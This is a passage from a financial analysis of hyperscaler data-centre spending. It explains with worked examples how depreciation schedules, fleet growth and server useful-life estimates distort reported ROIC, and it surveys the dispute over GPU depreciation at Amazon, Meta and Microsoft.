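With an immediate deduction, the after-tax IRR is the same as the pre-tax IRR. The tax reduces both the cost and the yearly cash by a fifth, as if the government bought a fifth of the servers and took a fifth of their earnings. The company still pays $20 of tax over the six years, as it would with the slower deduction, so it gains only from paying later. It still creates less value in dollars than it would with no tax.

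The deduction is worth less on a whole data centre than on the servers. American companies generally have to deduct the cost of a commercial building over 39 years, and they cannot deduct the cost of servers until the building that will house them opens. In the newsletter's case with a one-year delay, a 20% tax would reduce the 18% return to about 15% if the company spread the deduction over six years, or to about 17% if it deducted the whole outlay when service began. The company generally could not deduct the whole outlay then, because part of it pays for the building.

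A company also needs enough taxable profit to use the deductions. If two-thirds of Amazon's $220 billion goes on equipment, that is about $147 billion, while its worldwide operating profit before depreciation and amortisation was about $146 billion in 2025. Profits have grown since, but some are earned outside the United States, and some of the equipment is there too. Amazon may therefore have to save part of the deduction for later years. Delaying the whole deduction by a year would lower the after-tax IRR on the servers from 24.3% to 22.4%, still above the 19.9% from spreading it over six years.

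## How depreciation schedules shape reported ROIC

The $100 of servers in the earlier example has an IRR of 24.3%, but its ROIC differs from that in all six years because annual profit stays the same while book value falls.

| Year | Profit | Opening book value | ROIC | Depreciation that would hold ROIC at 24.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7 | 100.0 | 16.7% | 9.0 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 83.3 | 20.0% | 11.2 |
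| 3 | 16.7 | 66.7 | 25.0% | 14.0 |
| 4 | 16.7 | 50.0 | 33.3% | 17.4 |
| 5 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 50.0% | 21.6 |
| 6 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 100.0% | 26.8 |

These figures are before tax, to match the IRR. A 20% tax on profit would cut each ROIC by a fifth, which is why the first-year figure given earlier was 13.3%. The figures use capital at the start of the year, as *ROC, ROIC and ROE* (Damodaran, 2007) recommends, because money invested during a year generally earns nothing until the next.

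ROIC rises sixfold over the six years. Gjesdal (2003), in *The Accounting Rate of Return*, gives the general rule that, with level cash and straight-line depreciation, the accounting return on an asset rises T-fold over a life of T years. The rise is fast for a six-year asset because depreciation removes a sixth of the original capital each year. A thirty-year asset with the same $100 cost and the same IRR would make about $21 of profit a year, and its ROIC would rise from 21% in the first year to only 25% in the sixth.

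The last column of the table shows the depreciation that would make ROIC equal the IRR every year. In the first year, a 24.3% return on $100 is $24.3 of profit, which leaves $9.0 of the $33.3 cash for depreciation. The second year repeats the calculation with a book value of $91.0. Straight-line depreciation charges more than this schedule in the first three years and less in the last three, so it understates the return on new servers and overstates the return on old ones. A company would have to know the IRR in advance to use the schedule in the table's last column.

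### A fleet of different ages

A hyperscaler reports one return for servers of many ages. Suppose it buys $100 of the example's servers on the last day of every year. Once it has six vintages, each makes $16.7 of profit a year, for a total of $100. Their opening book values are $100, $83.3, $66.7, $50, $33.3 and $16.7, which add up to $350. ROIC is therefore 100 ÷ 350, or 28.6%.

Now suppose purchases grow by 50% a year. If the newest vintage cost $100, the five before it cost $66.7, $44.4, $29.6, $19.8 and $13.2. The six vintages cost $273.7 in total, and profit is a sixth of that, or $45.6. Their book values are $100, $55.6, $29.6, $14.8, $6.6 and $2.2, or $208.8 in total. ROIC is 45.6 ÷ 208.8, or 21.8%.

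The servers are identical in both fleets, but those in the growing fleet are younger on average. Profit is always a sixth of what the servers cost, while each year of age takes a sixth of the cost off their book value. For these servers, therefore:

ROIC = 1 ÷ (6 − average age)

The average age of the equipment, weighted by cost and measured at the start of the year, is 2.5 years in the steady fleet and 1.4 in the growing one. ROIC matches the IRR at an average age of about 1.9 years. Gjesdal proves that equipment ages affect ROIC only through their average, however uneven the purchases, in any straight-line fleet where cash is level or falls gradually by the same amount each year.

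| Yearly growth in purchases | Average age | ROIC | Cash left after buying the next vintage, per $100 of the newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20% | 3.1 years | 34.9% | $295 |
| 0% | 2.5 years | 28.6% | $100 |
| 24.3% | 1.9 years | 24.3% | $0 |
| 50% | 1.4 years | 21.8% | −$59 |
| 100% | 0.9 years | 19.6% | −$134 |

When growth equals the IRR, the company spends all the cash from its servers on new ones. Its capital then rises each year by that cash less depreciation, which equals its profit. If capital grows by 24.3%, profit must therefore be 24.3% of capital.

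Gjesdal credits the general formula to a theorem that Stauffer published in 1972. If g is the growth rate, C is today's value of the cash from $1 of servers, and D is today's value of the depreciation on it, both discounted at g, then:

ROIC = g × (C − D) ÷ (1 − D)

At 50% growth, C is 0.608 and D is 0.304, so ROIC is again 21.8%. The IRR is by definition the rate at which C equals 1, so when g equals the IRR, the fraction is 1 and ROIC equals g.

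Growth can therefore hide good projects, as some managers say. If purchases doubled every year, as Microsoft's spending on short-lived assets roughly did in the year to September 2026, servers with an IRR of 24.3% would have a reported ROIC of 19.6%. The gap widens if analysts divide profit by the average of opening and closing capital, as some prefer. Reported ROIC for the fleet growing at 50% would then be only 17.5%, because the average includes half of a large batch of new servers that has not yet earned anything.

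Negative free cash flow doesn't show whether a company is in this position. In the simple fleet, it means only that the growth rate exceeds the IRR, either because the company is expanding quickly or because its servers earn little.

### What happens when growth slows

If the company in the example stops increasing its server purchases and holds them at $100 a year, its ROIC rises for five years even though the servers themselves don't change.

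| Year | Profit | Opening capital | ROIC | Incremental ROIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year of 50% growth | 45.6 | 208.8 | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| 1 | 60.1 | 263.2 | 22.8% | 26.6% |
| 2 | 73.5 | 303.1 | 24.2% | 33.5% |
| 3 | 85.2 | 329.6 | 25.8% | 44.2% |
| 4 | 94.4 | 344.4 | 27.4% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 100.0 | 350.0 | 28.6% | 100.0% |

Incremental ROIC is even more misleading. Profit is still rising because each new vintage is larger than the one it replaces, but capital has almost stopped growing because depreciation nearly matches purchases. By the fifth year, an extra $5.6 of profit comes with only $5.6 of extra capital, so incremental ROIC is 100%, although none of the investments earns that return.

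The effect is large enough to hide a real decline in returns. Suppose that after growth stops, competition cuts the cash from each new $100 of servers from $33.3 to $30 a year, which lowers their IRR to 19.9%. Once the whole fleet consists of these less profitable servers, the company earns $80 a year on capital of $350, a ROIC of 22.9%. That is one percentage point higher than the ROIC it reported when its servers generated more cash and it was growing by 50% a year.

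*What Does Hyperscaler Capex Have to Earn?* (Shipp and Beale, 2026) uses analysts' estimates to model an average cloud business whose ROIC dips and then recovers as capex falls relative to revenue. The analysts also expect wider margins, which explain part of the recovery, but some of it would happen even if new data centres earned no more than today's.

### If older servers earn less

Growth lowers reported ROIC in these examples because the servers bring in as much cash in year six as in year one. If their cash falls quickly, growth raises reported ROIC. In the earlier example where yearly cash falls from $40 to $15, the servers have an IRR of about 17%. Under straight-line depreciation, their ROIC is 23% in the first year, 11% in the fourth and −10% in the sixth.

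A company with a steady fleet of these servers reports an ROIC of 15.7%, and one whose fleet grows by 50% a year reports 19.4%. In this case, fast growth makes the company's returns look better, and its reported ROIC would fall if growth slowed.

According to Gjesdal, straight-line depreciation gives an ROIC equal to the IRR at every age if the cash an asset generates falls each year by the IRR times the asset's cost, divided by its life. For $100 of six-year servers with an IRR of 24.3%, cash would have to fall by about $4 a year, from $41 in the first year to $20.7 in the sixth. Growth makes returns look worse than they are if cash falls more slowly than this, and better if it falls faster.

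An executive who blames growth for a low ROIC is also making a claim about how much servers earn in their last years. That claim is easier to defend for servers on long fixed-price contracts than for servers rented on demand.

### Can accounting returns reveal economic returns?

Economists have disagreed about this since the 1960s. Magni (2019), in *Accounting Measures and Economic Measures*, lists Harcourt (1965) and Solomon (1966) among the early studies. Harcourt compared businesses that differed only in how long their machines lasted, and found that accountants would report different returns even with the same true return and no uncertainty. In the example, a steady fleet of six-year servers with an IRR of 24.3% has a reported ROIC of 28.6%, while a steady collection of thirty-year assets with the same IRR has one of about 41%. ROIC climbs sooner when assets are short-lived, but in a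 mature business it overstates the return by less.

Solomon studied how depreciation methods, revenue patterns and growth affect accounting returns. Magni quotes his conclusion that when the accounting return and the internal rate of return disagree, "it is the book-yield measure which is in error".

Kay (1976), in *Accountants, Too, Could Be Happy in a Golden Age*, was more hopeful, showing that a weighted average of the accounting returns over an investment's full life equals the IRR. Each year's weight is its opening book value, discounted at the IRR. For the $100 of servers, the discounted profits add up to $50 and the discounted book values to $205.8, so the weighted average is 50 ÷ 205.8, or 24.3%. A simple average of the six yearly returns is 41%, because it counts the last year, when little capital is left, as heavily as the first. Kay's average also explains why a fleet's accounting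 return equals the IRR when purchases grow at that rate, because older vintages are then smaller by the same factor that discounting applies to the weights.

In *On the Misuse of Accounting Rates of Return to Infer Monopoly Profits*, Fisher and McGowan (1983) argued that nobody could "infer anything about relative economic profitability" from accounting returns. They were writing about antitrust, where lawyers and economists had used high accounting returns as evidence of monopoly. They gave examples in which companies with the same IRR reported very different accounting returns.

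In the main reply, *The Usefulness of Accounting Profit Data*, US Federal Trade Commission economists Long and Ravenscraft (1983) objected that the examples were extreme. Most used a depreciation method that charges far more in the early years, while a 1975 survey of 472 large manufacturers had found that companies depreciated about 80% of their assets by the straight-line method. They argued that the assumed IRR of 15% was also too high, because it was a return on shareholders' equity, and the return on total assets was 7.8%. Replacing 15% with 7.8% in one set of examples cut the largest error from 10.9 percentage points to 3.9.

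Long and Ravenscraft also cited Stauffer's work on nine industries where large errors were likely. Accounting and economic returns in those industries still had a correlation of 0.79. They also pointed out that random errors in company profits would weaken a statistical link between profits and monopoly rather than create a false one.

The case for using reported ROIC is good in studies of hundreds of companies but weaker for hyperscalers. Stauffer expected small corrections for most manufacturers because they built plants quickly and spent little on research, neither of which is true of Amazon or Microsoft. Errors that differ from company to company also tend to cancel out in a large sample. But the hyperscalers are all expanding quickly at the same time, so their errors probably run in the same direction, and averaging their ROICs would not remove the bias.

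*A Simulation Assessment of Three Methods for Deriving the Longrun Profitability*, by Salmi and Virtanen, tests three ways of estimating IRR on simulated company accounts for which the true IRR is known. Ordinary business cycles did little harm to the estimates, but large gaps between growth and profitability disrupted all three methods. A plain average of accounting returns did almost as well as Kay's method, which is somewhat reassuring for analysts with several years of stable data.

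Gjesdal proposes calculating the return twice, once with straight-line depreciation and once with an annuity schedule, which charges less at first and more later, as in the last column of the opening table. If cash flow is level or falls no faster than the dividing line above, the IRR lies between the two results. For the fleet growing by 50% a year, the two returns are 21.8% and 24.3%. The analyst has to guess the IRR to set up the annuity schedule, but a poor guess causes only a modest error. In one of Gjesdal's examples, a 25-year asset has an IRR of 12% and the analyst guesses 16%. The annuity method still gives 12.35% in the first year, so the analyst can see that the guess was too high. Outsiders also need to know how much equipment of each age the company owns, which is a harder problem.

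### When the useful life is too long

Suppose the company depreciates its servers over six years, but they are worth switching off after four. Their IRR is 12.6%. The next table compares what happens if the company keeps the six-year schedule until it retires the servers, shortens their useful life after two years, or uses four years from the start.

| Year | ROIC if it notices at retirement | ROIC if it corrects after year 2 | ROIC if it uses four years from the start |
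|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| 4 | 33.3%, then a $33.3 write-off | 0% | 33.3% |

Total profit over the four years is $33.3 in every column, but the six-year schedule doubles the profit in the first two years. In the first column, the write-off turns the fourth year's profit of $16.7 into a loss of $16.7. In the second, the company spreads the remaining $66.7 of book value over the last two years, so depreciation equals the cash earned and profit is zero.

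Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, describes both outcomes and says they give managers a reason to choose realistic useful lives, since managers have to explain either one to investors. Amazon, for example, took a charge of about $920 million when it decided to retire some equipment early. But Cooper adds that companies may leave losses on disposal out of the adjusted profit figures they promote, which weakens this incentive.

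Fast growth makes reported ROIC an even weaker guide to underlying returns. If a fleet grows by 50% a year and its servers last four years, but the company depreciates them over six, it reports a ROIC of 20.1% before write-offs. A fleet whose servers do last six years reports 21.8%. The gap is less than two points, even though the four-year servers have an IRR of 12.6% and the six-year servers 24.3%. After write-offs, the first fleet's ROIC is 15.1%, so an investor who treats the write-offs as unusual events would miss most of the difference between the two fleets.

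Damodaran advises spreading recurring charges over the years they relate to, even if the company calls them exceptional. Write-offs raise later returns by reducing capital. In Damodaran's example, a company spends $10 billion on an asset that earns $0.5 billion a year after tax, a return of 5%. It then writes off half the cost and reports a 10% return, although the asset earns no more than before. A hyperscaler's reported return would rise in the same way if it wrote down servers and kept running them, so analysts need to add past write-downs back to capital.

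Residual income, which is profit less a charge for the capital in use, gives the right total over the equipment's whole life even when the assumed useful life is wrong. With a 10% cost of capital, the six-year servers have residual income of $6.7 in their first year ($16.7 less 10% of $100), rising to $15 in the sixth. Discounted to the date of purchase, the six amounts are worth $45, the same value calculated earlier from the cash flows. Magni notes that the two values match under any depreciation schedule. For the servers that last four years, residual income is the same in the first three years, but the discounted total after the write-off is only about $6. The method therefore doesn't protect an investor who has to decide in year two.

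### Equipment that is not yet in service

Half-finished data centres and servers waiting for power add to invested capital as soon as the company pays for them, but depreciation starts only when they are ready for use. Alphabet reports these as assets not yet in service, and Shipp and Beale include a share of them in the capital of Alphabet's cloud business.

Suppose that every vintage waits a year before it starts work, as in beelicapital's model, so that its IRR is about 18%. The wait affects reported ROIC very differently depending on growth:

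- The steady fleet has $350 of servers at work and $100 waiting, and makes $100 of profit. ROIC falls from 28.6% to 22.2%.
- The fleet growing by 50% has $208.8 at work and $150 waiting, and makes $45.6. ROIC falls from 21.8% to 12.7%.

With the delay, a company whose projects return 18% could report anything from 12.7% to 22.2%, depending on how fast it was growing. Long and Ravenscraft's corrected figures follow the same pattern. For an IRR of 15%, a six-year life and no delay, accounting returns fall from 15.2% with no growth to 14.5% with 30% growth. With a one-year delay, they fall from 18.1% to 12.2%.

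An analyst could exclude equipment that is not yet in service, which brings the growing fleet's ROIC back to 21.8%. This is a fair way to judge how well the running servers perform, but it leaves out the cost of the delay. A company that always has a year's purchases standing idle earns less for its shareholders than one that doesn't. When the $150 of idle equipment enters service, it will also add $25 a year in depreciation, and profit will fall if customers are slow to arrive.

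### Measuring returns with cash instead

Some analysts try to avoid depreciation. Damodaran describes cash ROIC, which adds depreciation back to after-tax operating profit and divides the total by the original cost of the assets plus working capital. If tax is ignored, the servers in the example have a cash ROIC of 33.3% at every age and growth rate. This removes the distortion from age, but it treats the cash flow as permanent, so cash ROIC is well above the IRR.

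Cash flow return on investment (CFROI) corrects this. It is the IRR on the assets' original cost if they generate this year's cash flow in every year of an assumed life. In the example, CFROI is 24.3% whether the servers are new or old and whether the fleet is steady or growing.

The full method also adjusts the original cost for inflation, to give a return after inflation. Damodaran works through a company with $90 million of yearly cash after tax, $650 million of five-year-old fixed assets and $100 million of working capital. At 2% inflation, the fixed assets would have cost about $717 million in current money, which brings the total investment to $817 million. The assets have ten years left of a fifteen-year life, so the CFROI is 7.04%. The same company has an ordinary ROIC of 10% and a cash ROIC of 12%. CFROI is the lowest of the three partly because only it adjusts for inflation, and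 investors should compare it with an inflation-adjusted cost of capital.

The analyst still has to assume a useful life, which is also the disputed assumption in depreciation. For the example's servers, assuming six years gives a return of 24.3%, and assuming four gives 12.6%. The analyst at least has to state the assumption, and can try several.

CFROI doesn't correct for equipment that is waiting to enter service. If every vintage waits a year and the analyst includes the idle equipment at cost, the steady fleet has a CFROI of 18%, close to its true return. The fleet growing by 50% a year has a CFROI of only 8%, because more than a third of the money spent went on equipment that is not yet in service.

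Damodaran thinks CFROI works best for companies that make the same kind of investment again and again. A company that buys servers every year fits that description, unless it also owns the buildings. In the example, $100 of servers and a $50 building bring in $33.3 a year between them. Their average life, weighted by cost, is 14 years, which gives a CFROI of about 21%. This is far too high because it assumes the servers keep earning for eight years after they wear out. Dividing the total cost by yearly depreciation gives a life of 8.2 years and a CFROI of about 15%, much closer to the 14% that the building and five successive sets of servers would earn over thirty years.

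## How companies set useful lives, and the dispute over them

Under US accounting rules, each company estimates the useful lives of its own equipment. Usvyatsky (2025), in *Depreciation of GPUs*, quotes guidance from the accounting firm PwC that the estimate should reflect how the company intends to use the asset. The estimate can therefore differ from the asset's economic life and from how long the asset would physically run. A company that trains AI models around the clock may wear out its chips faster than one that uses them for lighter work, so the two can properly choose different useful lives for the same chips.

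Jassy's claim that Amazon's equipment lasts five or six years matches the useful lives in Amazon's accounts. The match is weak support because Amazon's management supplied both numbers. Auditors check that a company has evidence for its estimate, but the evidence usually supports a range of estimates.

The yearly charge also depends on residual value, the amount the company expects to get for the equipment when it stops using it. Depreciation covers only the cost less this amount. Suppose one company plans to keep $100 of servers for six years and then scrap them, while another plans to sell the same servers after three years for $40. The first charges $16.70 a year. The second spreads $60 over three years and charges $20 a year. Its useful life is half as long, but its yearly charge is only a fifth higher. Cooper makes this point against critics who compare companies by useful life alone.

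### What happens when a company changes its estimate

When a company changes the useful life of its equipment, it doesn't restate past profits. It spreads the equipment's current book value over the new remaining life. US rules treat this as a change of estimate, not the correction of an error. According to Usvyatsky, anyone calling the old estimate an error would have to show that it was unreasonable given what the company knew at the time, or that the company had broken the accounting rules.

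Under this treatment, extending useful lives raises profit substantially but temporarily. If the life of new servers rises from four years to six, the yearly charge on $100 of servers falls by a third, from $25 to $16.7. For two-year-old servers, the remaining $50 is spread over four more years instead of two, so the yearly charge halves to $12.5.

Suppose a company buys $100 of servers at the start of every year and depreciates them over four years, for a total charge of $100 a year. It then raises the useful life to six years and keeps buying at the same rate. Depreciation falls to $52.5 in the first year, rises to $69.2, $85.8, $94.2 and $98.3 over the next four, and returns to $100 in the sixth. A growing company keeps some of the reduction for longer, because its fleet always has more new servers than old ones.

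A similar fading seems to have happened at Microsoft, which raised the useful lives of its servers and network equipment from four years to six in July 2022. In the second financial year after the change, the gross margin of its cloud business slipped to 71%. Without the effect of the change, the margin would have risen slightly, according to the filing quoted in Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years*. Cooper thinks investors should worry more about such distortions than about whether the estimates are honest.

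### From three or four years to six

Server lives of three or four years were once common. By 2024, the largest companies had moved to five or six.

| Company | Start of change | Useful life | First-year depreciation | First-year net income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | January 2022 | Servers 4 → 5 years, networking 5 → 6 | −$3.6bn | +$2.8bn |
| Amazon | January 2024 | Servers 5 → 6 | −$3.2bn | +$2.5bn |
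| Amazon | January 2025 | Some servers and networking 6 → 5 | +$1.4bn | −$1.0bn |
| Meta | 2022 and 2023 | Servers 4 → 4.5 → 5 | — | — |
| Meta | January 2025 | Most servers and networking 5 → 5.5 | −$2.9bn | +$2.6bn |
| Microsoft | July 2022 | Servers and networking 4 → 6 | — | — |
| Alphabet | By early 2023 | Servers 4 → 6 | Several billion dollars lower | — |

The Amazon figures come from Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, which quotes the company's filings. The entries for Alphabet and for Meta's earlier changes come from *GPU Depreciation*, an unsigned compilation, and are less reliable.

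The figures for the 2025 changes at Amazon and Meta are not quite comparable, because Amazon's includes equipment bought during the year, while Meta's covers only equipment already in service when the year began. Meta's 2025 profit therefore probably gained more than the table shows.

The companies gave operational reasons for extending useful lives. Amazon cited improvements in its hardware, software and data-centre design, and Microsoft cited software that made its equipment more efficient to run. These reasons are plausible, but they mostly concerned ordinary servers. Usvyatsky notes that many data centres at the time relied heavily on CPUs, the general-purpose processors in most computers, and that the companies later applied the same lives to fleets with many more GPUs. Usvyatsky thinks the better criticism is that the companies did not revisit the estimate when the equipment changed.

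### Amazon and Meta go opposite ways

On 1 January 2025, Amazon cut the useful life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five. Its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* attributed the change to the "increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI. Alongside the cut, Amazon took a charge of about $920 million for retiring equipment early.

The shorter life added $217 million to Amazon's depreciation in the first quarter of 2025 and $392 million in the third. Amazon did not say how much equipment it had moved to five years. Moving new equipment from six years to five adds 3.3% of its cost to yearly depreciation, so $1.4 billion of extra depreciation over the year corresponds to roughly $42 billion of equipment on average, or less if some of it was older. Amazon spent three times that on property and equipment in 2025. The change looks like a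 judgement about one part of the fleet, and does not show that Amazon had lost confidence in a six-year life generally.

On the same day, Meta lengthened the estimated useful life of most of its servers and networking equipment from five years to five and a half. Meta (2025) expected the change to reduce depreciation that year by about $2.9 billion. The saving was worth $1.00 a share, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*. Meta's total depreciation and amortisation for 2025 was $18.3 billion, and would have been about 16% higher without the change. *GPU Depreciation* states that Meta left AI servers out of the extension, but Meta's annual report makes no such exception.

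Critics have treated the contrast between Amazon and Meta as proof that managers choose whatever useful life suits their profits. Cooper disagrees, since companies with different replacement plans should have different useful lives. Amazon rents its servers to customers who may insist on the newest chips, while Meta runs its own apps and can more easily move old machines to less demanding work. That difference could justify a gap of half a year, but it doesn't fully explain why two companies watching the same technology changed their estimates in opposite directions on the same day.

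Usvyatsky expected companies with six-year lives to follow Amazon, but the largest had not done so in their latest annual reports, which *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) compares. Alphabet generally uses six years and Microsoft two to six, and neither reported a new change for servers. CoreWeave, a smaller company that specialises in renting out AI chips, also uses six years, having moved from five in January 2023.

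### What one year is worth on $100 billion of equipment

| Useful life | Yearly depreciation | Yearly saving from the last year added | Yearly profit if cash is $33.3bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $33.3bn | | $0 |
| 4 years | $25.0bn | $8.3bn | $8.3bn |
| 5 years | $20.0bn | $5.0bn | $13.3bn |
| 6 years | $16.7bn | $3.3bn | $16.7bn |
| 7 years | $14.3bn | $2.4bn | $19.0bn |

Extending the useful life of equipment from n years to n + 1 reduces yearly depreciation by the equipment's cost divided by n × (n + 1). For $100 billion of equipment, going from five years to six therefore reduces yearly depreciation by $100 billion ÷ 30, or about $3.3 billion. Going from three years to four reduces it by two and a half times as much. If the four largest hyperscalers spend about $490 billion on equipment in 2026, using a life of five years instead of six would add about $16 billion a year to their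 depreciation on that equipment.

Useful-life estimates also matter more now because depreciation is taking a larger share of revenue. At AWS, it rose from $2.8 billion, or 11% of revenue, in the first quarter of 2024 to $7.3 billion, or 19%, in the first quarter of 2026.

The choice of useful life does not change the price of the servers, what customers pay to use them or when the company retires them. Nor does it change the tax bill, since tax law has its own depreciation schedule. Total cash and the IRR are therefore the same, as is total profit over the time the servers run. For example, a company might earn a total profit of $100 billion on servers that run for six years. If it depreciates them over five years, it reports $13.3 billion of profit a year for five years, then $33.3 billion in the sixth. If it depreciates them over six, it reports $16.7 billion every year.

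ROIC changes, but not always in the direction critics assume. The next table uses the earlier server fleets, which bring in a third of their cost each year and actually run for six years.

| Yearly growth in purchases | ROIC with a five-year schedule | ROIC with a six-year schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.3% | 28.6% |
| 24.3% | 24.3% | 24.3% |
| 50% | 20.0% | 21.8% |

Depreciating servers over a longer life raises profit in the early years, but it also leaves more book value in invested capital. In a fleet of constant size, the extra capital outweighs the extra profit and ROIC falls. ROIC rises instead when purchases grow faster than the servers' IRR of 24.3%. Hyperscalers' purchases have lately grown faster than that, so longer lives have probably improved their reported returns. The same accounting would hold their ROIC down once growth slowed.

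### Michael Burry's charge

In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, accused the hyperscalers of stretching useful lives to inflate profits. He called this "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that the industry would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

Burry's main assumption is that AI hardware has an economic life of two to three years, in line with how often Nvidia replaces its chips, while companies depreciate it over five or six. He estimated that if the life is three years, Oracle would overstate its 2028 earnings by about 27% and Meta by about 21%, according to *GPU Depreciation*.

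If servers last three years but a company depreciates them over six, it records $16.7 too little depreciation a year on each $100 of servers for the first three years. A company that buys $100 of servers at the start of every year understates depreciation by $16.7 in the first year, $33.3 in the second and $50 in the third. The three-year total is $100, or one year's purchases. A total of $176 billion would therefore fit an industry that bought about $176 billion of equipment a year, or about $235 billion if it spread its purchases evenly through each year.

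Spending has since risen far beyond that. At $490 billion of equipment a year, the same calculation gives an understatement of $370 billion to $490 billion over three years, so if Burry is right about how long the hardware lasts, his total is much too low.

If servers lasted only three years, those with a three-year payback would never make a profit, which would be a bigger problem than the accounting. A six-year depreciation schedule would hide this only until the company wrote off the remaining half of the cost.

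*Lifespan of AI Chips* (Kshirsagar, 2025) had argued for an even shorter life, of one to three years, a month before Burry's posts. Kshirsagar, who runs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, cited an unnamed Google architect who thought heavily used GPUs would last one or two years, and three at most. He added that Nvidia's Blackwell chips run AI models four to five times faster than the previous generation, which could make older chips uneconomic even if they still worked.

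Kshirsagar applied this to Microsoft. If half of its roughly $80 billion of yearly AI spending went on hardware, depreciation would be about $13 billion a year over a three-year life and about half that over six years. He called the difference a subsidy that lets Microsoft and its partner OpenAI charge low prices while customers are choosing a supplier. But a longer depreciation schedule brings in no cash, so it cannot pay for a price cut. It could help indirectly if higher reported profits persuaded investors to provide money more cheaply, as Kshirsagar also suggested. He invited corrections to the analysis.

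### The replies

Nvidia sent Wall Street analysts a memo disputing Burry's claims. According to National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025), the memo said that Nvidia's customers depreciate GPUs over four to six years because that is how long they have seen the chips last. Nvidia has an interest in customers expecting long lives, since they would pay less for a chip they expected to last two years.

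Several other replies dispute the link between Nvidia's product cycle and the life of a chip, since an old chip keeps some value as long as customers will pay more to use it than it costs to run. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* accepts that longer lives raise reported profit, but argues that companies can move older GPUs from training to less demanding work. Goldman Sachs has argued that rents for older chips support lives of five to six years. Shaping Tomorrow's *AI’s Reported Profits Rest on an Accounting Guess* (2026) answers that such lives are unproven for the newest training chips, now that Nvidia brings out a better one every year. MBI Deep Dives, once a critic of the schedules, decided in *Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule* that readers who objected had the better arguments.

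The word "fraud" is the weakest part of Burry's case. The companies publish their useful lives and, for many of the changes, the effect on profit, so an investor who prefers a three-year life can recalculate the results. Burry's case is stronger on the pattern of the changes, because almost all of them raised profit until 2025, as Cooper concedes.

The dispute was still going a year later. At a conference in November 2026, Nadella said that software could keep old hardware productive for longer (Rajgopal, 2026, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*). Rajgopal objects that a chip can keep working even if its depreciation is wrong or the investment earns too little. A chip in its fifth year may still run but earn so little that most of its cost should have been charged to earlier years.

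This would not necessarily show up as a write-down under US rules. A company has to write down equipment only if it expects the equipment to bring in less cash than its book value, without discounting for time. Suppose the example's servers are two years old, with a book value of $66.7, and their yearly cash drops from $33.3 to $17 for the remaining four years. They would bring in $68, just enough to avoid a write-down, but at a 10% cost of capital they are worth about $54. Companies usually apply the test to groups of assets, so extra cash from some equipment can also offset a shortfall from the rest.

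Zeoli (2026) argues in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that both camps are disputing the wrong number. He cites a research cluster where operators replaced fewer than 1% of their GPUs a year, which counts against the claim that chips burn out in one or two years. But he still thinks hyperscalers' margins look too good, because GPUs earn most of their money early, while straight-line depreciation spreads their cost evenly over their useful lives.

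Straight-line depreciation is a convention, and accounting rules also allow methods that charge more at the start. One of them, sum of the years' digits, charges 6/21 of a six-year server's cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second and so on down to 1/21. On $100 of servers, that comes to $52.40 in the first two years, compared with $50 under straight-line depreciation over four years. A company could therefore keep its six-year life, switch to this method, and report less profit over the first two years than if it had kept straight-line depreciation and cut the life to four.

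According to the same National Law Review article, Nvidia's H100 systems, launched in 2022, sold for less than half the price of new ones by their third year. Critics often quote figures like this, but a six-year straight-line schedule also leaves half the cost on the books after three years, while Burry's three-year life would leave nothing.

### Buildings and their parts

In the main change to useful lives in 2026, Microsoft extended the lives of its buildings from 15 years to 25, based on its operating history and how long it expects to use them. On $100 billion of new buildings, that would cut yearly depreciation from $6.7 billion to $4 billion. This $2.7 billion reduction is smaller than the $3.3 billion reduction from adding one year to the life of $100 billion of servers.

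Hood said the change would affect only the timing of depreciation and add very little to operating income in the year to June 2027. Part of the reason may be that Microsoft depreciates leased property over the lease term if that is shorter than the useful life, so a data centre on a 15-year lease stays on a 15-year schedule. The change has a larger effect on which future leases count as capex. A Morningstar analyst quoted by CFO Dive (2026) did not find the change controversial, and 25 years is well short of the 40 that Amazon allows for some buildings.

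A single useful life can still give the wrong depreciation charge for a data centre, even if it is a fair average. International accounting rules require a company to depreciate each significant part of an asset over its own life. An aircraft's frame and engines, for example, wear out at different rates. US rules do not require this, and Cooper considers the omission a bigger problem than the useful lives themselves.

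Suppose the $50 building in the earlier example consists of a $20 shell that lasts forty years and $30 of power and cooling equipment that lasts fifteen. Depreciating them separately gives $0.50 a year for the shell and $2 for the equipment, or $2.50 in total. Depreciating the whole building over its cost-weighted average life of 25 years gives only $2 a year. By the time the equipment needs replacing, the company has recorded $7.50 too little depreciation.

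Using the average life understates the yearly cost because the parts that wear out first account for most of it. This can also happen with computing equipment. If $60 of accelerators last four years and $40 of racks and cabling last eight, depreciating them separately comes to $20 a year, while using their cost-weighted average life of 5.6 years gives about $17.90. The gap disappears if the company always replaces everything together, because the racks and cabling then last only as long as the accelerators.

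Microsoft publishes useful lives as ranges, so it may already use shorter lives for some parts of its buildings. Investors can't tell from a range how much equipment has a life near either end. Cooper therefore accepts that early depreciation on AI infrastructure may well be too low, as Burry says, but blames US rules, not dishonest estimates.

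## How long older chips keep earning

An AI chip's working life can end in three ways. The chip can break, it can bring in less than it costs to run, or its owner can remove it while it is still making money because a newer chip would make more from the same electricity. Burry based his estimate of two to three years on Nvidia's yearly releases. A new release ends an older chip's life only if it pushes the older chip's rent below its running cost, or if power is so scarce that the owner has to remove the older chip to run a new one.

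### When to switch a chip off

Once a chip is running, its purchase price no longer matters, because switching it off won't bring the money back. If the chip has no resale value, it is worth running as long as

share of hours rented × hourly rent > running cost per hour.

Running cost here means only what the owner would save by switching off, mainly electricity, cooling and repairs.

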